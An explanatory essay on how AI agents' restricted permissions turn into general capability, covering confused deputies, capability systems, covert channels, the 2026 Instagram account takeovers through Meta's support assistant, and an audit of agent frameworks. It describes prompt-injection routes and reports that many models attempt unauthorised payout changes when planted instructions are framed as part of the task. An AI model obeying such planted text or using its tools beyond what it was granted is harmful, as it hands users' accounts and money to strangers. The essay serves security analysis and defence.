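# How restricted permissions given to AI agents are converted into general capability, and how to prevent it

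## How a restricted permission becomes a general one

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to choose and carry out the steps of a task, such as searching the web, writing files, paying for services and asking other programs for help. Whoever sets the agent to work normally limits the resources it can use, for example to a fixed sum of money or a single account, and allows them only for that task. These limits can fail even when nobody openly breaks them. The agent, or someone who gains access to it, can exchange, lend or resell a resource, or combine it with another, to get something that serves purposes the giver never approved. Governments have had the same problem with food benefits and foreign aid, and operating system designers faced it long before language models existed, so much of the useful evidence is older than AI agents.

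### Four limits on one agent

Suppose that a small travel company asks an agent to build a website that compares ferry timetables. The company gives the agent $100 of prepaid credit with a search service, a $100 budget for purchases, an account with a cloud provider for renting computers, and permission to message the company's other agents.

The agent uses the search credit through an application programming interface (API), the set of requests that one program can send to another. When the agent needs a timetable, the language model writes a structured request with the name of the search tool and the search terms. The software around the model sends the request and adds the result to the text that the model reads next. Engineers call this a tool call. In *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, a review of 89 sources, Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) treat the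 call as the moment that matters for security, because the model only proposes an action and something outside the model has to permit or block it.

The credit pays only for searches, so the company need not worry that the agent will spend it on advertising. The search service also need not worry that it is supplying strangers on a customer's account.

The budget guards against runaway spending, and its size is realistic. In April, the web hosting company Cloudflare (2026) described a system, built with the payments firm Stripe, that lets an agent open an account, start a subscription and register a web address. Stripe sets a default limit of $100 a month for each provider, in case the agent "starts buying dozens of domains". The programmer Simon Willison (2026) argues in *We're going to need default hard budget caps on pretty much everything* that a cap must cut the service off, because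 charges can continue for hours before anyone reads a warning email sent at midnight. Google Cloud introduced spending caps in July 2026, and Amazon's cloud business AWS followed in September. All of these caps limit how much can be spent, but not what the money can buy.

The risk with the cloud account is damage to other systems. Stripe lets developers keep separate credentials for development and the live service, and puts agents in the development environment by default, so that an agent that departs from its instructions does not affect anything customers use. The ferry agent can likewise access only its own project.

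The right to send messages can let an agent use another agent's rights, though it looks like the mildest of the four. The agent can ask the accounts agent whether an invoice has arrived without gaining any of that agent's rights, but this separation lasts only as long as the accounts agent maintains it. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a framework for deploying agents across organisations, notes that this kind of misuse depends on the receiving agent treating the request as authorised. It also describes a variant in which an agent without a permission launches a second agent to take the forbidden action.

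### Permission and authority

All four limits concern *permission*, which is what a rule directly allows a program or agent to do. *Authority* is wider and includes everything the program or agent can bring about, including through others that act for it. *Paradigm Regained*, by Miller and Shapiro, drew this distinction by adapting earlier work on how rights spread through a computer system. In their example, Alice has permission to read a file and to talk to Bob, who does not have permission to read the file. If Alice sends Bob copies of the text, he has authority to read the file, though he still lacks permission.

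The computer scientist Alan Karp gave a more everyday example when replying to Nicol (2026) in *Permity*, a mailing-list thread about these two words. Only the administrator and the web server have permission to read the file that contains a website's home page, but the server shows its contents to every visitor. Someone who looked only at permissions would wrongly conclude that the file is a safe place for secrets. Karp also noted that a party's authority changes when the program it calls changes its behaviour, even though the permission to call it stays the same.

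This limits what anyone can learn from a list of permissions. Miller and Shapiro show that if no chain of permitted contacts connects Bob with the file, he cannot get at it. If there is such a chain, the list shows only that he might, and a better answer requires knowing how each program along the chain behaves. The ferry agent has no permission to pay invoices, but whether it has the authority depends on how the accounts agent responds to a confidently worded message. When the accounts agent runs on a language model, nobody can determine that response by reading its code.

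*Delegation* means passing a permission, or the use of it, to another program or agent. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) stresses that delegation transfers responsibility and authority as well as dividing up the work. It proposes that each hand-over narrow the permission to what the sub-task needs, down to particular operations such as reading certain rows of a database.

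Many services grant permissions in a form that is very easy to delegate. A *bearer credential* is a key or access token that works for anyone who holds a copy. (Access tokens are unrelated to the text tokens that AI companies use to meter their models.) Jones and Hardt (2012) define bearer tokens this way in *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework*, the internet standard for them, and an ordinary API key has the same property. Surapani and colleagues note that the service cannot distinguish the intended agent from an intruder with the same key. The ferry agent's search credit depends on a key of this kind.

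### Conversion and its price

A resource is *fungible* to the extent that its holder can exchange it for other resources at little loss. Cash is almost perfectly fungible, while a credit for ferry searches is not, at least at first sight. Computing power is more fungible than its technical character suggests, especially for an AI agent. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on the legal liability of agents, observes that more computing power lets an agent take more reasoning steps, keep more memory and run larger swarms.

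*Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) considers how far a whole market of AI agents can be sealed off from the human economy. If the agents traded in their own currency, the human economy would be partly insulated from failures among them. But people would want to exchange that currency for ordinary money, computing power or actions in the real world, and each exchange would weaken the insulation. The paper argues that a fully sealed market would be useless. Single permissions have the same problem, because a search credit has to produce answers that somebody wants, and those answers are already worth something to other people.

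*Conversion* means turning a resource granted for one purpose into one usable for other purposes. The *discount* is the share of the resource's value lost in conversion. If an agent converts $100 of search credit into $60 of cash, the discount is 40 percent.

*Laundering* is conversion through steps that each look permitted, so that the original restriction is lost from view. The word comes from crime, where the UNODC, the United Nations office on drugs and crime, divides the process into placing the money, disguising its trail and bringing it back as apparently legitimate funds. Laundering a permission resembles the middle stage. But criminal money is illegitimate from the start, whereas a search credit is legitimate until it is misused. The United Nations definition, reproduced in APG's *The International AML/CFT Standards*, also depends on what the launderer knows and intends, while a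 chain of programs can lose a restriction without anyone wanting to hide it. *Agent Approval Laundering* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) already uses the word in this looser way, applying it to approval records that truthfully name the command a person approved but omit effects of that command.

*Displacement* is the use of a restricted resource for spending already planned, which frees unrestricted resources. If the travel company had set aside $100 of its own for searches, the credit frees that $100 for any use, even though the receipts correctly show that the credit was spent only on searches. Earmarked aid can have the same effect. According to Devarajan and Swaroop, in *The implications of foreign aid fungibility for development assistance*, it often pays for what a government would have bought anyway.

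### The routes

The ferry agent's four resources can become general along six routes.

An agent may use its permissions for the wrong party. For example, an agent searching for timetables may read a page containing a line, invisible to human visitors, that tells it to do something else. Hiding instructions in content an agent reads is called prompt injection. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, David C gives the example of a job applicant whose CV contains hidden text ordering the screening system to approve it for interview. A language model processes its owner's instructions and the stranger's text as one stream, with no firm boundary between them. He argues that designers should therefore assume an attacker can do through the agent whatever the agent's tools can do. Security engineers call such a program a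 confused deputy because it uses its own authority for someone who lacks it and cannot tell whose authority applies.

Someone can also repackage restricted access as general access. Suppose the travel company pays for a general language model to answer questions about ferries in a chat window on the finished website. A programmer elsewhere writes a small program that sends his own questions to the window and collects the replies. He now has a general-purpose model at the company's expense, and from the outside his program looks like any other model API.

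Resale takes little work because a bearer credential is easy to copy. The seller sells the search key for less than the list price, the buyer uses it to search for any subject, and the search service receives valid requests from an account in good standing.

The holder can also put the resource to another use without involving anyone else. The computers that the ferry agent rents for a website can mine cryptocurrency just as well. The provider bills by the hour, and an hour of mining costs the same as an hour of serving timetables.

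A purchase may give an agent new access. In the arrangement Cloudflare describes, an agent that starts without an account ends with an account, a web address and an access token for putting code online. If this costs $30 of the $100, the agent has only $70 left to spend but can do more than before, and a spending cap doesn't measure that increase in what it can do.

Finally, an agent can combine permitted steps to do something that no single permission allows. An agent that may read the customer list to write a newsletter, and may also send messages, can send the list to an outsider. Sometimes the agent combines only information. Surapani and colleagues describe a personal assistant that has permission to read a calendar, a location history, email and contacts, and infers relationships that none of the four revealed. This route is the hardest to express in money because nothing is exchanged.

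Real incidents can combine several routes. For example, a hidden instruction might lead an agent to make a purchase, and someone might then try to sell the access token that comes with it. Each step makes it harder to connect what is being sold with the original permission, such as a budget for a ferry website.

### An accounting aid

A simple product helps to compare controls:

general value obtained = face value × (1 − discount) × chance that the conversion passes

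This calculation gives the average result of an attempt, before any penalty. It is not meant as a theory. All the numbers in the following example are invented.

Under a weak control, the key to the $100 search credit works for anyone and for any search. Buyers pay 70 percent of list price and nine sales in ten go through, so the holder can expect to make $100 × 0.7 × 0.9 = $63. Under a strong control, the key works only from the company's own agent, and the service compares each search with the stated task. The holder can then offer only a clumsy, narrow search service worth 20 percent of list price, and one attempt in ten passes, so the expected value falls to $100 × 0.2 × 0.1 = $2. The lower price alone would reduce the expected value to $18, and the lower success rate alone would reduce it to $7.

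| Control on the $100 credit | Discount | Chance of passing | General value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 30% | 90% | $63 |
| Conversion made costlier | 80% | 90% | $18 |
| Conversion made easier to catch | 30% | 10% | $7 |
| Strong (both) | 80% | 10% | $2 |

The expected value of $2 assumes a single attempt. If a failed attempt carries no penalty and leaves the credit intact, the holder can try again. With a 10 percent chance each time, at least one of ten independent attempts succeeds about 65 percent of the time, which raises the expected value to roughly $13. A check that only rejects a request is therefore much weaker than one that also suspends the account. Even with one attempt per credit, someone who holds a thousand such credits can expect $2,000 from them.

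The discount and the risk of detection are not independent either. Buyers pay less for a key that may soon stop working, so better detection also raises the discount. Anyone who takes the discount from market prices and then multiplies by the risk of detection may therefore count the same risk twice. The formula also measures the holder's gain, which can differ greatly from the giver's loss. Under the weak control, for example, the search service may supply the full $100 of searches while the seller collects $70.

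For displacement, the formula puts the general value near the full $100 under either control. The discount is close to zero because the company wanted the searches anyway, and the chance of passing is close to one because there is no violation to detect. The formula gives no usable answer for the right to send messages or for combinations of permitted steps, because neither has a face value. A message that costs nothing to send, for example, may lead to a large payment.

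### What to ask of each case

The ferry agent example raises five questions that also apply to real cases: what the giver restricted, what the resource became, whom it passed through, how much of its value the conversion destroyed, and which check could have detected the conversion, and at which point. The resold search key was restricted to one company's searches, and it was converted into cash by selling it to a buyer at a 30 percent discount. The company's spending cap could not have caught the sale, because spending stayed within the limit. The search service might have caught it by comparing the searches with the purpose of the account.

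## The compiler that overwrote a billing file

The name "confused deputy" comes from an accident at Tymshare, a company that rented out time on shared computers. In *The Confused Deputy*, Hardy calls his account "a nearly true story" because he changed some inessential details. A customer typed a file name into a compiler, the program that translates source code into instructions a computer can run. Tymshare lost its billing records as a result, even though the operating system worked as designed.

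### Two permissions in one program

Tymshare kept the compiler in a system directory called SYSX. Any customer could run it and name a file to receive optional debugging output. Tymshare's programmers had altered the compiler to collect statistics on which language features people used, and to write them to a file called STAT, also in SYSX. To make that possible, they gave the compiler a "home files license", which let a program write to any file in its own directory. SYSX also held the billing records, in a file called BILL.

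One customer learned the name BILL and gave it as the destination for the debugging output. The compiler passed the name to the operating system to open for writing. The operating system checked the compiler's license, which covered everything in SYSX, and opened the file. The debugging output then replaced the billing records. Although the customer had no permission to write to BILL, the compiler gave him the authority to overwrite it.

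Hardy finds a problem with each of the obvious fixes. The compiler could refuse to write to any file outside the customer's own directory, but customers have good reasons to send output elsewhere. It could refuse to write to files in SYSX, but the debugging code was older than the name SYSX, and someone with legitimate access to that directory might want output there. Refusing only BILL would leave other sensitive files in SYSX, such as STAT, unprotected, and somebody would have to change the compiler every time a new one appeared.

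The debugging code was correct when its author wrote it. It became wrong when someone added the license so that the compiler could write statistics, and to notice this they would have had to check every place where the compiler wrote a file. Changing the operating system's general rules didn't help much. Each clause that allowed more made some secure program insecure, and each restriction broke a legitimate program. The last time Hardy wrote down the condition for opening a file, it contained fourteen "ands" and "ors".

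Tymshare eventually added a "switch hats" system call, which let a program choose, before opening a file, whether to use its own license or the permissions of the customer who had started it. If the compiler chose the customer's permissions for the debugging output, an attempt to open BILL would correctly fail. But some applications soon needed to choose among more than two sets of permissions, and nobody could see how to extend the call to the system's other kinds of permission, which did not involve files.

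### Joining the name to the right

Hardy traced the problem to the compiler getting the file's name from the customer and its permission to write the file from Tymshare. The request to open the file did not record that the name and the permission came from different parties.

A *capability* is an unforgeable reference that both names an object and allows its use. With capabilities, Tymshare would give the compiler a reference to STAT and no license for the rest of SYSX. A customer who wanted debugging output would pass the compiler a reference to his own file. The compiler would use Tymshare's reference to write the statistics and the customer's to write the debugging output. It would not need a list of forbidden files, because a customer without a capability for BILL would have none to pass, and the compiler would no longer turn typed names into files.

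Hardy had feared that capabilities would fill most of a system's storage. But he reports that systems built on them were usually smaller than equivalent systems with access lists, because capabilities replaced many separate mechanisms. He was senior architect at Key Logic, whose KeyKOS operating system used capabilities throughout, so he was not a neutral judge.

Some parts of ordinary operating systems already work this way. Miller and Shapiro compare two Unix commands that copy a file. The command "cp foo.txt bar.txt" gives the copying program two file names as text. The program has to open the files itself, so it needs permission for every file that its user might name. In "cat < foo.txt > bar.txt", the user's command shell opens both files first and gives cat the open connections. Both commands copy the file, but cat could do so with access to only those two files.

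### Ambient authority

The cp program relies on *ambient authority*, meaning permissions that apply to whatever a program does without the program choosing which one to use. In *Capability Myths Demolished*, Miller, Yee and Shapiro compare this to a building without keys, where each door opens by itself for anyone entitled to enter. A visitor running errands for two employers cannot tell which employer's permission opened a door, so he cannot keep their business separate. Keys would let him do so if he chose the key before reaching the door. If he tries every key until one works, he can make the same mistake as Hardy's compiler.

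*Testing for a confused deputy vulnerability* (Karp, 2019) describes a quick check for such designs. Alice calls Bob's service and names Carol's service as an argument. If Bob cannot call Carol with Alice's permissions, the design is vulnerable, because he can use only his own. A design that lets Bob log in as Alice would pass the test, but Karp objects that it gives Bob far more authority than the job requires.

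Miller and colleagues dispute three common beliefs about capabilities, including the belief that they are equivalent to access control lists. At any one moment, both systems can hold the same table of rights, with a row for each user or program and a column for each file. An access control list stores a column with the file, while a capability system stores a row with the program. But a list attached to a file only points back to users, so a program needs a separate name to find the file, and that separation between name and permission caused the accident at Tymshare. The lists also need stable names for the parties on them, so in practice they name user accounts, and each program a user starts runs with all of the account's permissions.

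Rajani, Garg and Rezk later used a small formal language to prove that access control and capabilities differ, in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*. Every program that runs under their capability rules also runs under their access control rules, but the reverse is not true. Access control lets a program hold a reference it may not use and stops it when it tries to use it, while their capability rules keep it from ever obtaining the reference.

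Miller and colleagues also reject the belief that capabilities spread without limit, because in most real capability systems a message can travel only along a capability. Alice can give Bob access to Carol only if she already has access to both, so two groups of programs with no path between them can never acquire one. W. E. Boebert had argued the opposite in 1984, describing an attack in which one program writes a capability into shared memory as if it were data, and another program reads it and uses it to leak secrets. His attack works where a capability is just a string of bits, but not in systems that store capabilities separately from data, as nearly all capability systems do.

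Contrary to the last belief, a capability can be taken back. Alice cannot remove one from Bob's memory, but she can give him a capability for a small forwarding program, which passes his messages to Carol until Alice turns it off. If Bob has shared his access with Ted, Ted loses it at the same moment. David Redell described this method in 1974. One drawback, which Miller and Shapiro point out, is that a security officer who lists everyone with permission to use Carol will find the forwarder but not Bob.

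Miller and colleagues concede that the beliefs about spreading and revocation are true of a simpler model, in which a capability is like a door key that its holder can copy for anyone. A bearer credential, such as the ferry agent's search key, fits this model. The search service can cancel the key, but the travel company cannot cut off one recipient of a copy without cutting off everyone else who uses the key.

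### Confusion that capabilities do not prevent

Rajani and colleagues also asked whether capabilities stop every confused deputy attack. They define a program as free of such attacks if, for each protected location, either the attacker's actions don't affect what ends up there or the attacker could have written the same thing directly. Under this definition, capabilities stop the attack on the compiler's output file, but some other attacks still work.

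In what the paper calls a value attack, a trusted program copies a value from a location the attacker can write to into one the attacker can't. The attacker never names the protected location, and the trusted program is allowed to write there. The paper compares this to SQL injection, in which a web server passes a visitor's text to a database and the text changes what the database does. In another example, the attacker controls a single yes-or-no value, and the trusted program writes 41 or 42 depending on what it reads. Language-model agents are exposed to both kinds of influence, because the text they read affects how they use permissions they properly hold.

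The definition is so strict that some harmless programs fail it. Even a sound compiler lets customers affect the billing file, because a longer program costs more to compile. A designer can therefore mark such a step as intended. The proof that capabilities stop all remaining attacks requires that trusted code never hold a reference to a protected location, which would rule out almost all useful programs. The alternative is to label every value with the least trusted source that influenced it, and to block low-trust values from protected locations. The full version, which also tracks influence through yes-or-no choices, stops every attack in the paper's language but slows programs down.

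Practitioners reach a similar view less formally. In July, Karp (2026) asked in the mailing-list thread *Confused deputy* whether anyone had proved that a capability system cannot contain a confused deputy. William Leslie replied that it certainly can, since a deputy may keep its capabilities in a table and let each client pick one by name. Miller added that a deputy is safe if its clients can refer to things only by passing it capabilities, but that many normal deputies do not meet this strict condition. He thinks most of those are safe too, though this simple argument cannot prove it.

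### Whether a right can leak

In Hardy's case, the right to write in SYSX stayed with the compiler. In other systems, rights can pass from one party to another. *Protection in Operating Systems* (Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman, 1976) showed that no general method can determine who could end up with a right once it is granted.

Their model starts from the table of rights described above, which computer scientists call an *access matrix*. Its rows are subjects (active parties such as users and running programs), and its columns are objects, which include files and the subjects themselves. A fixed list of commands can change the matrix. Each command checks that certain rights are present, then performs a series of simple operations, each of which enters or deletes a right or creates or destroys a subject or an object. In one of their examples, Sam creates two files, Code and Data, which makes him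 their owner. He then gives Joe the right to execute Code and to read Data.

A command *leaks* a right when it adds that right to a cell that lacked it. Sam's gifts to Joe are leaks, so a leak need not be harmful. A starting position is safe for a right if no sequence of commands, however long, can leak it. For this test to be informative, Sam should first take himself out of the matrix, along with anyone else he trusts not to pass the right on.

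The proof uses the matrix to simulate a Turing machine, an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape, one cell at a time. Harrison and colleagues represent each tape cell by a subject, and each subject owns the next, which keeps the cells in order. Each subject holds a right over itself that stands for the symbol in its cell. The subject for the cell being read also holds a right over itself that stands for the machine's current state. A command simulates one move by replacing the rights for the old symbol and state with rights for the new ones. When the machine reaches unused tape, the command also creates a subject for the new cell. The right that stands for the final state leaks exactly when the machine reaches that state. An algorithm that could always detect leaks could therefore tell, for every Turing machine, whether it will ever reach its final state, and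 mathematicians had long known that no algorithm can do this.

The paper also shows that, for at least one fixed set of commands, no algorithm works on every starting position. If commands cannot create anything, the question becomes decidable, but answering it probably takes time that grows exponentially with the size of the matrix. The question is also decidable if each command performs only one operation, though the paper acknowledges that such systems are too restricted to be interesting.

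In *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, Tripunitara and Li corrected two errors in Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman's paper. The proof about single-operation commands wrongly assumed that deletions never matter, and the method for asking about one particular file did not work. Tripunitara and Li also confirmed that the main result holds under a more natural definition of safety, under which a system is unsafe if a right can appear where it was absent at the start.

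Researchers have proved that safety is decidable for at least three protection systems, though according to Miller and Shapiro, people often misread the theorem as showing that it never is. It is "depressingly easy" to design a set of rules that makes safety undecidable, so an engineer who wants an answer has to choose rules that permit one.

### Take and grant

Researchers developed the take-grant model in response to the 1976 result. Snyder (1980), in *Theft and Conspiracy in the Take-Grant Protection Model*, draws a system as a graph. Subjects and objects are points, and an arrow from one point to another carries the rights that the first holds over the second. "Objects" here means only passive things such as files. Besides ordinary rights such as reading, there are two special ones, called take and grant. Subjects can change the graph by four rules:

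- **Take:** a subject with the take right over a point can copy any right which that point holds over something else.
- **Grant:** a subject with the grant right over a point can give it any right which the subject itself holds over something else.
- **Create:** a subject can create a new point and hold any rights over it.
- **Remove:** a subject can give up rights that it holds.

This example is Snyder's, except that the right is reading. A and C are programs, and B is a file. A holds the grant right over C, and C can read B. A cannot yet read B, and it cannot take that right from C, because it can only give rights to C.

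| Step | Rule | New arrow |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A creates D, with take and grant rights over it | A to D: take, grant |
| 2 | A grants C the grant right over D | C to D: grant |
| 3 | C grants D the right to read B | D to B: read |
| 4 | A takes from D the right to read B | A to B: read |

The new point D serves as a drop box. C can put rights into it and A can take them out, so rights can move from C to A, against the direction of the only arrow between them.

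The same trick works in general, which makes the model easy to analyse. If every point is a subject, A can acquire a right exactly when a chain of take and grant arrows, pointing in any direction, connects A to a holder of that right. A computer can check this in time proportional to the size of the graph. Passive objects cannot apply rules, so only certain patterns of arrows can carry rights across them, but the test is still just as fast. *Practical Take-Grant Systems*, a doctoral thesis, concludes that the model can be used to find weaknesses in an existing system once some extensions are added.

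### Theft and conspiracy

The test above assumes that everyone cooperates. In the example, A fails unless C carries out step 3. Snyder therefore defines theft more narrowly, as a case where a party gains a right it lacked although no original holder ever grants that right to anyone. He proves that a subject can steal a right exactly when it can obtain the take right over one of the original holders.

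A cannot steal the right to read B. Only C originally holds that right, nobody has the take right over C, and no rule can create a take right over an existing point unless someone already holds one. But if the arrow from A to C carried take instead of grant, A could copy the right in one step while C did nothing. Under the definition, an owner may still help the thief in other ways, such as by handing over a different right that the thief can use to get the first. Snyder allows this because someone might trick the owner into it.

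He then counts the conspirators, meaning the subjects that must each apply at least one rule. For each subject, he collects the points it can reach directly by following take arrows, or take arrows and then one final grant arrow. He links two subjects if their collections share a point where a right can change hands, which excludes points from which both can only take and points to which both can only grant. The minimum number of conspirators is the number of subjects on the shortest path from one that can supply the recipient to one that can draw on the holder. In the example it is two, A and C, since D is passive. If there were a take arrow from A to C, it would be one.

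The number of parties needed for a transfer roughly indicates how hard it is to arrange. Five strangers are harder to recruit than one, but the count also treats five programs with the same owner as five parties. The count is less useful after a transfer, because the participants can remove the rights they used and hide the route. *Conspiracy and Information Flow in the Take-Grant Protection Model* (Bishop, 1996) extended the count from rights to information and applied it to a network to narrow down who could have taken part in a theft.

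### The proxy argument

*The Transfer of Information and Authority in a Protection System* (Bishop and Snyder, 1979) explains that forbidding every transfer of rights is not enough, because information can be transferred without the right to it. Bishop and Snyder call this *de facto* transfer, and they call transfer of the right itself *de jure*. Miller and Shapiro later adapted this distinction into permission and authority. The original take-grant model covers only *de jure* transfer, so Bishop and Snyder added four rules for the *de facto* kind.

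The same reasoning applies to rights other than reading. If a program can use a resource and exchange messages with an outsider, it can carry out the outsider's requests with its own right and return the results. The resource receives a valid request from the right's proper holder. Making the right impossible to copy does not prevent this, because nobody copies it. If the travel company locked the search key inside tamper-proof hardware, the ferry agent could still run a stranger's searches and send back the answers.

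In *Blocking Delegation is an Anti-pattern*, Karp uses this argument against systems that forbid people to pass on their permissions. He imagines someone who may query and update a database and wants to run a query with a program she only half trusts. If the system allowed delegation, she could give the program permission only to run queries. If it does not, she may be tempted to hand over her own credential, which also allows updates, and the records will no longer show who did what. Instead of blocking delegation, Karp would ask people not to do it and would log the exceptions.

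His case is strongest for employees who want to get their work done, most of whom will follow a reasonable request. It is weaker for someone who wants to sell access, who will ignore the request and avoid the log. Blocking copies also achieves more than he suggests. A seller who has to act as a proxy must keep relaying every request, and cancelling the seller's account cuts off all the buyers at once. Making a right uncopyable therefore raises the discount on conversion but doesn't make conversion impossible.

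### Controlling the channels

The proxy argument depends on the holder being able to communicate. Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, had already asked how to prevent this. In his setting, a customer runs someone else's service program and wants to be sure it cannot send her data to its owner.

The program can write to its owner's files or send the owner a message, and an operating system can block these routes fairly easily. But the program can also encode data in the bill for its services, which the owner has to see. It can open and close a file in a pattern that another program detects by trying to open the same file. It can also vary how heavily it uses the computer, so that a program running alongside it can detect the machine speeding up and slowing down. Lampson calls paths of this last kind *covert channels* because nobody intended them to carry information.

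Total isolation would stop every leak, but Lampson considers it impractical. He proposes instead that a confined program may call only programs that are themselves confined or that the customer trusts, and that the customer determines everything the program sends through its remaining channels. This includes the bill, much as a company determines a supplier's bill by sending a purchase order. For covert channels, the operating system would have to slow the program down or add meaningless activity. Lampson warns that this may be inefficient, and suggests limiting how much each channel can carry as a less wasteful option.

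Miller and Shapiro show how capabilities handle the ordinary channels, but they set covert channels aside. The customer receives the service as code and starts it herself, so it begins with only the capabilities she supplies. The method cannot confine a program that is already running elsewhere, because the customer cannot tell what it was connected to before. Even with capabilities, confinement can be hard to establish by examining the code in advance, so *Capability confinement by membranes* (Jaradin, Spiessens and Van Roy, 2005) proposes a mechanism that helps enforce it while the program runs.

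Limiting a channel's capacity hampers a proxy much more than it hampers the theft of a key. A covert channel that carries one bit per second can leak a 256-bit key in a little over four minutes, after which whoever receives the key no longer needs the channel. A page of search results with 50,000 characters, at eight bits each, would take more than four and a half days, and so would each further page of that length. So a slow channel is tolerable only if the program never sees the key as text. Capability systems that separate capabilities from data already work this way.

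Most useful programs need a much wider channel than that. The ferry agent has to send searches and publish what it finds, so an agent willing to help a stranger could publish answers for him too. The company could follow Lampson's approach and fix the form of everything that leaves the agent, for example by accepting only port names and departure times. The agent could still help strangers, but it could give them little except ferry timetables.

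Capabilities solved Hardy's problem because the compiler's programmers wanted the same outcome as Tymshare and lacked only a way to keep the two permissions apart. Keeping permissions apart doesn't stop a holder that willingly lends one, because it knows whose permission it is using and for whom. The giver can grant a narrower permission from the start, or route it through a forwarder that can cut off the holder and everyone borrowing from it at once. But the giver has to notice the lending before cutting it off, and each borrowed request looks like the holder's own.

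## AI agents that use their authority for the wrong person

In the spring of 2026, attackers took over thousands of Instagram accounts by asking Meta's customer-support agent for password resets. The failure resembled the one at Tymshare. Meta had given the software the right to reset passwords, and the software used that right on the accounts attackers named without checking whether the attackers owned them.

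### The Instagram takeovers

Meta (2026) released its AI support assistant across Facebook and Instagram in March. Besides answering questions, the assistant could carry out requests on Facebook, such as resetting a password or changing profile settings. Meta planned to extend this ability to Instagram. The company had also begun offering the assistant to people who could not log in to either service, starting with selected cases in the United States and Canada. These users are hard to serve safely because they cannot prove who they are by logging in.

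Krebs on Security (2026) describes a video, which pro-Iranian hackers posted on Telegram, that shows how to take over an Instagram account through the Meta AI assistant meant to help owners recover their accounts. The attacker requested a password reset, opened a chat with the assistant and told it to link the target's account to a new email address. The assistant sent a one-time code to that address, and the attacker used it to set a new password. On the last weekend of May, attackers defaced the accounts of the Obama White House and of the Chief Master Sergeant of the US Space Force. The hackers also claimed to have taken short account names with a resale value of more than half a million dollars. According to The Next Web's *Hackers asked Meta's AI chatbot to hand over Instagram accounts*, sellers advertised stolen names in the same Telegram channels that spread the method.

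Meta wrote in its *Incident Notification* (2026) to the attorney general of Nebraska that the tool itself "worked properly and functioned as intended". It blamed a bug in "a separate code path", which failed to check that the email address in the request matched the address on the account. When the addresses differed, the system should have rejected the request, but it sent a reset link to the stranger.

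Krebs on Security quotes Ian Goldin, a threat researcher at Lumen's Black Lotus Labs, who compares support chatbots to human staff that a caller can trick into granting access. If Meta's explanation is right, though, nobody had to trick the model, and an ordinary web form with the same bug would have sent the same links. Comparing two email addresses takes no judgement, so training the model to be more suspicious would have been a poor substitute for that check. Meta's defence of the tool is still rather generous, because an assistant that can start a password reset is unsafe if the code that carries out the reset is unsafe.

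Meta's entry in the Office of the Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026) lists 20,225 people affected by a breach that began on 17 April and that Meta discovered 44 days later, on 31 May. That figure is more likely a maximum than a minimum, although this week in security's *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked* reports it as "at least" 20,225. In Nebraska, Meta counted 37 users without two-factor authentication whose passwords the tool had reset and whose accounts an outsider had probably entered. Meta called this count an upper bound because some of those users may have been recovering their own accounts.

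Two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity such as a code sent by text message, protected the accounts that used it, as the hackers confirmed in their own posts. It worked because the login system required the second proof separately, even after the password was changed.

Meta disabled the tool on the day it discovered the attacks, cancelled the outstanding reset links and made affected users authenticate again. Its spokesman said on the Monday that the company had fixed the problem, but The Next Web reports that more users lost access the next day. Meta promised to add the missing comparison before relaunching the tool. That will work for people who have forgotten their password but can still read their email. Someone who has also lost access to their email account needs a link sent to a new address, which is what the attackers asked for, so Meta will have to find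 another way to identify that person.

### Exposing a tool and authorising a call

Most developers build agents with a framework, which is ready-made code that passes a model's requests to tools and returns the results. In *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, Mellafe Zuvic (2026) examined whether common frameworks check each request before carrying it out. The title's "capability gates" are lists of the tools available to an agent, not capabilities in Hardy's sense.

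Suppose a support agent has a tool for issuing refunds. The model fills in the amount and the account, and the framework checks that the tool exists and that the request has the right form, with a number for the amount and text for the account. A $5,000 refund to a stranger passes both checks. The developer allowed the agent to issue refunds by giving it the tool, but unless other software checks whether this amount may go to this account, the values the model fills in determine who is paid and how much. The model may have just read an email in which the stranger supplied the account number.

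Mellafe Zuvic read the public source code of specific versions of LangChain, its companion LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and the Stripe Agent Toolkit. All of them limit which tools an agent can use, but none checks the values in a request against a policy by default. LangChain finds the tool by name and runs it with the model's input. LlamaIndex does much the same. If the model names a tool that doesn't exist, LlamaIndex informs the model but doesn't record a security event. Stripe lets developers restrict the kinds of action an agent can take and the rights of the underlying API key. Within those restrictions, its toolkit forwards whatever amount, customer and price the model supplies.

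These findings concern default behavior, and developers can add a human approval step in LangChain or LlamaIndex. Stripe's servers, which Mellafe Zuvic did not audit, may also make checks. To confirm what the code suggested, he gave LangChain a prepared model output that called for changing a merchant's payout account to an attacker's. LangChain made the change in a simulated payment system. Because he wrote the output himself, the test shows only that the framework would not stop such a call.

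A companion test measured how often 27 models produce such calls when instructions are planted in material they read during a task. Twelve cheaper models attempted an unauthorised action in 60 percent of trials on average, compared with 19 percent for fifteen flagship models. Individual models varied widely. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini made the attempt in every trial, GLM-5.2 in 9 percent and a preview of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro in none. The trials took place in a sandbox, so the figures count attempts, not successful thefts. They date from June and cover no model released since.

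The wording of the planted instruction made a large difference. In separate paired trials, Mellafe Zuvic compared a blunt instruction with one that presented the same action as necessary for the user's task.

| Model | Attempts after a blunt instruction | Attempts when it seemed part of the task |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7 | 28% | 100% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0% | 57% |
| Mistral Large | 3% | 46% |
| Latam-GPT, in English | 32% | 52% |
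| Latam-GPT, in Spanish | 24% | 4% |

A developer who tested Gemma with only blunt instructions would have concluded that it was immune. The Spanish result is in the opposite direction, perhaps because Latam-GPT handled Spanish attacks better or because it had trouble producing tool calls in the required format. The table has 46 to 74 paired trials per row, all from one author's set of attacks, so it is better evidence that wording matters than of how any particular model would behave in use.

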